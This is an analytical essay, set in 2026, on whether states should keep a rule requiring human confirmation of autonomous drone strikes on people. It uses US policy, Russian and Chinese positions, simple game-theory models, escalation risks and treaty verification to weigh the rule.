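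In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China to break any promise to comply. The commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, later backed the company behind the Bumblebee drone. Some senior US defence leaders have also said that their country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

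### What American policy now allows

The US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026. The document is unpublished, but Bloomberg News reviewed it in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. This is a move from requiring human confirmation towards giving a human a veto, and only if the person monitoring can stop a strike in time. The chapter adds that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

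This forecast is about targeting in general and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023, still governs such weapons. President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, required a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no reliable public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, though it may have done so quietly.

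Trump complained in the memorandum that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he gave no examples. He also required American military AI to be controllable, which he defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Either a veto or a confirmation rule would meet that definition.

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It wants to nominate the commander by 7 January 2027 and have a first working version of the command by 1 October, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command "remains a concept", according to The National Law Review. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and some of the planned powers over budgets and purchasing may need new legislation.

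### What Russia and China have said

China appears more open to limits on autonomous weapons than Russia does, but the limits it proposes are narrow. In a 2022 working paper for the UN experts, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed their characteristics, including no human control throughout the mission and no means of stopping the weapon once it starts. A drone that picks its own human targets but has an off switch might not be covered by the ban. Russia has argued that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

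Russia and China each could have blocked the November mandate in Geneva, but both let it through. Neither has promised to require human confirmation of strikes on people. There is much more evidence about Russian practice than Chinese, because China has not fought a recent war in which outsiders could observe its weapons.

### Two states and one choice

A simple model can test whether an enemy's refusal to confirm strikes is a reason to stop confirming them. Suppose a state that drops the rule gains *v* from additional strikes on people and loses *e* through errors and lost control. If the enemy drops the rule, the state loses *h* from the enemy's additional strikes. The table gives the state's net result in each case, with zero as the result when both sides keep the rule.

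| | Enemy keeps the rule | Enemy drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the rule | 0 | −*h* |
| State drops the rule | *v* − *e* | *v* − *e* − *h* |

In either column, dropping the rule changes the state's result by *v* − *e*, so it helps the state only when *v* is greater than *e*, whatever the enemy does. An enemy without the rule does real harm, but dropping the state's own rule doesn't undo it.

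Suppose *v* and *h* are both 6 and *e* is 8. If the enemy has dropped the rule, a state gets −6 by keeping it and −8 by dropping it, so the state should keep the rule. If *e* is only 2, the state gets −2 by dropping the rule, so it should drop it. The enemy reasons the same way, and both end up at −2 when they could have had zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by abandoning a restraint but both do worse than if neither had. It arises only when *v* − *e* is above zero and below *h*. If *v* − *e* is greater than *h*, both sides prefer a war without the rule.

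Carns's argument depends on the enemy's choice changing the value of the state's own, and this model includes no reason why it would. One plausible reason is that enemy drones that attack without waiting may kill a unit's operators or force its soldiers to act sooner, leaving the unit less time to confirm its own strikes. Suppose *v* is 4 against an enemy that confirms and 8 against one that doesn't, while *e* is 6. Dropping the rule then leaves the state worse off by 2 in the first case and better off by 2 in the second.

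Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither side wants to drop the rule first, but each will drop it if it expects the other to. A false belief that the enemy will drop the rule could be enough to make a side abandon it, so the accuracy of claims about adversaries matters a good deal.

The enemy's choice could also make *v* smaller. If an enemy replaces most of its infantry with robots, there are fewer people to strike, and strikes on robots don't need confirmation. The model also counts only military effects. A government that thinks it wrong to kill someone without a human decision would need *v* to exceed *e* by enough to outweigh that objection too.

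### Whether adversaries will skip confirmation

The best evidence that Russia has stopped confirming some strikes comes from the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* reports that, as far as was publicly known, AI drones had previously needed an operator to confirm the target, and that Russia now seems to have dropped this requirement. But the drone's software had apparently selected propane tanks, not people, so the case shows only that Russia will let a drone choose an object.

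To go from attacking objects to attacking people, Russia might only need to train the same drone to recognize people and allow it to attack them. Developers typically train this kind of software on thousands of images of broad categories, such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times. That makes the critics' prediction believable, but it isn't evidence that Russia has already done this.

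A senior British military official claimed in a December lecture in London that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine", the Financial Times reports. The public evidence for this is weak. The most direct claim comes from a supplier describing a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut that he or she did not attend. The Financial Times also reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can find and strike infantry as well as 47 preset categories of military equipment, but it does not report how often the drone does so without approval.

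Automatic air defences don't support the claim, because the rule covers only strikes on people. Suppose an enemy has 1,000 autonomous weapons, of which 940 shoot at missiles and aircraft, 50 hunt for radars and ten search for people. A state with the rule could match all but the last ten without breaking it.

Still, the critics' objection doesn't depend on an enemy having already skipped confirmation. Governments plan for wars ten years away, and they would be unwise to assume that every enemy will confirm strikes when doing so becomes inconvenient. Some adversaries probably won't, but it is harder to judge how much they would gain.

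### How large the advantage would be

No known war has pitted an army that confirmed its strikes on people against one that generally didn't, so any estimate of the rule's effect in such a war depends on assumptions. But Ukraine shows how much an army can do with people choosing the targets. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to the Reuters report *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times. People control most of those drones remotely, so a confirmation rule would barely slow them down.

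The earlier jamming example gives a rough idea of what Ukraine might gain by going further. When jammers cut off 30 drones out of 100 before anyone could confirm a target, letting those drones search alone raised the number of hits from about 53 to 64, or by 21%. Suppose drones cause 70 of every 100 enemy casualties, and the 21% increase applies to all 70. Drones would then cause 85 casualties, and the total would rise from 100 to 115. If jammers cut off only 10 drones in 100, the total would rise to 104, and if they cut off 60, to a little over 150.

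These gains assume that a drone searching alone succeeds half as often as one with a confirmed target, which may be generous. They also do not account for wrong strikes. But an extra 15 casualties per 100 would be valuable in a war of attrition, and critics are right to treat it as significant.

A force could get the same result under the rule by sending more drones. It would need 21% more if jammers cut off 30 in 100, 75% more if they cut off 60, and five and a half times as many if they cut off 90. The smaller increases might be affordable when drones are cheap, but they also require more crews, which an army short of soldiers may not have. With 90 in 100 cut off, sending more drones would no longer be sensible, and the force would have to rely on fibre-optic cables, artillery or better radios.

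The Pentagon's reasons for its new command mostly concern advantages that a state could pursue while keeping a confirmation rule. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", as Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. He wants to bring operators and manufacturers together so they can improve weapons faster. The approved mission is to build affordable uncrewed weapons in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange".

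### Mistakes that an enemy can provoke

The cost *e* depends partly on the enemy, who can try to make unconfirmed strikes go wrong. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that opponents can corrupt a weapon's training data, deceive its sensors or exploit patterns in its behavior, and so turn reliance on autonomy into "a targetable vulnerability". It also argues that targeting software may still report high confidence when it makes mistakes in surroundings unlike those in its training data.

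Decoys are a simple example. Suppose a state's drones attack anything shaped like a man with a rifle, and the enemy puts out enough cheap mannequins to attract half of them. If each drone costs $500, the state spends $1,000 for every drone that attacks a real soldier. An operator might notice that a mannequin hasn't moved for a minute. Good decoys fool people too, but they would have to fool both the software and the operator.

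An enemy might also try to steer a weapon towards people whose deaths would do political damage. US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon whether adversaries want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to make American forces lose access to allied bases and airspace. He also asked how it would prevent manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. His questions are not evidence that an adversary is planning this. But two mistaken shootdowns effectively took Patriot out of the 2003 war, so an enemy would have good reason to try to cause the same result on purpose.

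American officers know about this risk. Semafor quotes a senior special operations officer who urged troops to make sure AI uses force only where they want it to. Better software would lower *e* and weaken this reply if it improves faster than the enemy's methods of deceiving it.

### When machines react to machines

Matching an enemy's speed can also start a fight that neither government wants. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer imagined two forces of autonomous weapons watching each other at close range during a crisis, each needing to react within seconds. One side's software could mistake a harmless signal for an attack and fire, and the other side's weapons might fire back before any commander understood what had happened. The two sides could not test this interaction beforehand because neither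 would let the other examine its software.

Scharre makes a similar argument, comparing the danger to that of automated share trading, which became too fast for human traders to follow. Stock exchanges can suspend trading after a sudden crash, but no outside authority can do the same in a battle. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, he describes Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a warning of five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and correctly concluded that the warning was false. Scharre asks whether an AI system would have made the same judgement.

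Petrov's situation was very different from that of a drone operator looking at a treeline, and a rule about strikes on people would not cover missile warnings. It also would not cover the mistaken Ukrainian strike on a Latvian oil facility. Latvia is a NATO member on good terms with Ukraine, so the same mistake by a Russian drone might have caused a much more dangerous crisis, with or without a confirmation rule.

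Governments often react more strongly to dead soldiers than to lost machines. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory attack, saying it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate. Requiring confirmation for strikes on people therefore covers some of the mistakes most likely to make a crisis worse.

Suppose two states each keep 50 armed drones over a tense border, and each drone has a one in 100,000 chance per day of wrongly attacking a soldier. The risk of at least one such attack is about 0.1% per day and 16% over a six-month crisis. If operators stop 60% of the mistakes, as in the earlier worked example, the six-month risk falls to about 7%. Operators could also hold back a second strike while commanders contacted the other side.

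The argument matters less once a full-scale war has begun, as between Russia and Ukraine, because an accident can't start fighting that is already under way. People can also escalate a crisis, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their system had correctly identified. Still, if Altmann and Sauer are right, dropping the rule is more dangerous when the enemy has also dropped it, because the two sides' machines can then react to each other. An enemy without the rule may therefore increase both *v* and *e*, and Carns's argument holds only if *v* increases more.

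### Limits that both sides accept

In a prisoner's dilemma, both states would benefit from an agreement to confirm strikes, but each would benefit even more by cheating, so they would want some way to check on each other. In an assurance game, neither gains by cheating first, so they mainly need to convince each other that they are keeping the rule. Both cases depend on verification, which is very hard when the rule is implemented in software.

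Inspectors can count tanks and missile launchers, but a drone that waits for an operator's confirmation may be physically identical to one that doesn't, with only a setting to distinguish them. An army could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other after they leave. It would also be reluctant to let foreigners study its targeting software, because they might learn how to defeat it.

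Wreckage can provide evidence after a strike, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, though those findings became public only seven weeks later. Russia could make the next investigation much harder by encrypting the drone's computer and fitting an antenna that the drone doesn't need.

Armies could instead keep records that they can't easily alter. Mark Gubrud and Altmann suggested a version of this in 2013. For each strike, the system would store the picture, the operator's approval and the time. The army would then hand over a short code calculated from that record. The code wouldn't reveal the record's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. If another state later questioned the strike, the army could show the record and use the code to prove that it was the original.

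This would make it difficult to invent an approval afterwards, but an army could still leave a strike out of the records, claim that the enemy had destroyed the records, or have a clerk approve everything without looking. States might find it easier to verify a narrower rule, such as a ban on drones that hunt for people and have neither an antenna nor a cable. Such a drone can't receive an approval once it is in the air, and an inspector can see that without reading any code.

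### The right to leave

A treaty could let a state stop confirming strikes if its enemy does. Many states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons on a similar condition, that it would no longer bind them against an enemy that used such weapons first. A clause like this reassures a government that it won't be the only one following the rule, and the threat of retaliation gives its enemy a reason to comply.

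The clause is useful as a threat, but carrying it out makes sense only in some cases. If *e* is greater than *v* whatever the enemy does, the state harms itself by leaving. If *v* is always greater, the state had reason to leave even before the enemy did, unless staying might keep the enemy in. The clause fits best when unconfirmed strikes become worthwhile only because the enemy is using them.

Somebody also has to decide whether the enemy broke the rule. In wartime each side will suspect the other, and a government that wants to leave can cite a single ambiguous wreck as evidence. Waiting for proof could take weeks, but leaving on suspicion could end the agreement over a mistake. A long notice period makes a mistaken exit less likely but adds to the delay, and the mine treaty's six-month period did not stop five European states from leaving when they felt threatened. The people who lose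 protection, such as a wounded conscript or a farmer near the front, may have had no part in the violation.

### Building the option without using it

Most armies will probably choose Carns's proposal to keep the ability to remove the human "when required." A state would develop and test weapons that can strike people without confirmation, but require confirmation until an enemy forced it to change. If its drones were otherwise ready, it could take a day or two to switch thousands of them to unconfirmed strikes with a software update. Most of the delay in switching would come from establishing what the enemy was doing. A state that keeps this ability takes little military risk by following the rule in peacetime.

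An enemy who knows that a state could drop the confirmation rule overnight will be alarmed and prepare as though the rule were already gone. Those preparations will then seem to confirm the first state's fears. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people would prevent this by also forbidding states to hold such weapons in reserve.

A software supplier can't be relied on to enforce the confirmation requirement either. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. When Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took coercive action against it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

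A state could deliberately slow the switch by building the confirmation requirement into hardware. For example, a drone's warhead might arm against a person only after receiving a signal from a sealed component that only an operator's approval can activate. If workshops could replace 200 of these components a day, converting 10,000 drones would take 50 days, and an enemy might notice the work in time to respond. The state would also spend those 50 days without the full benefit of its reserve, which Carns wants to avoid.
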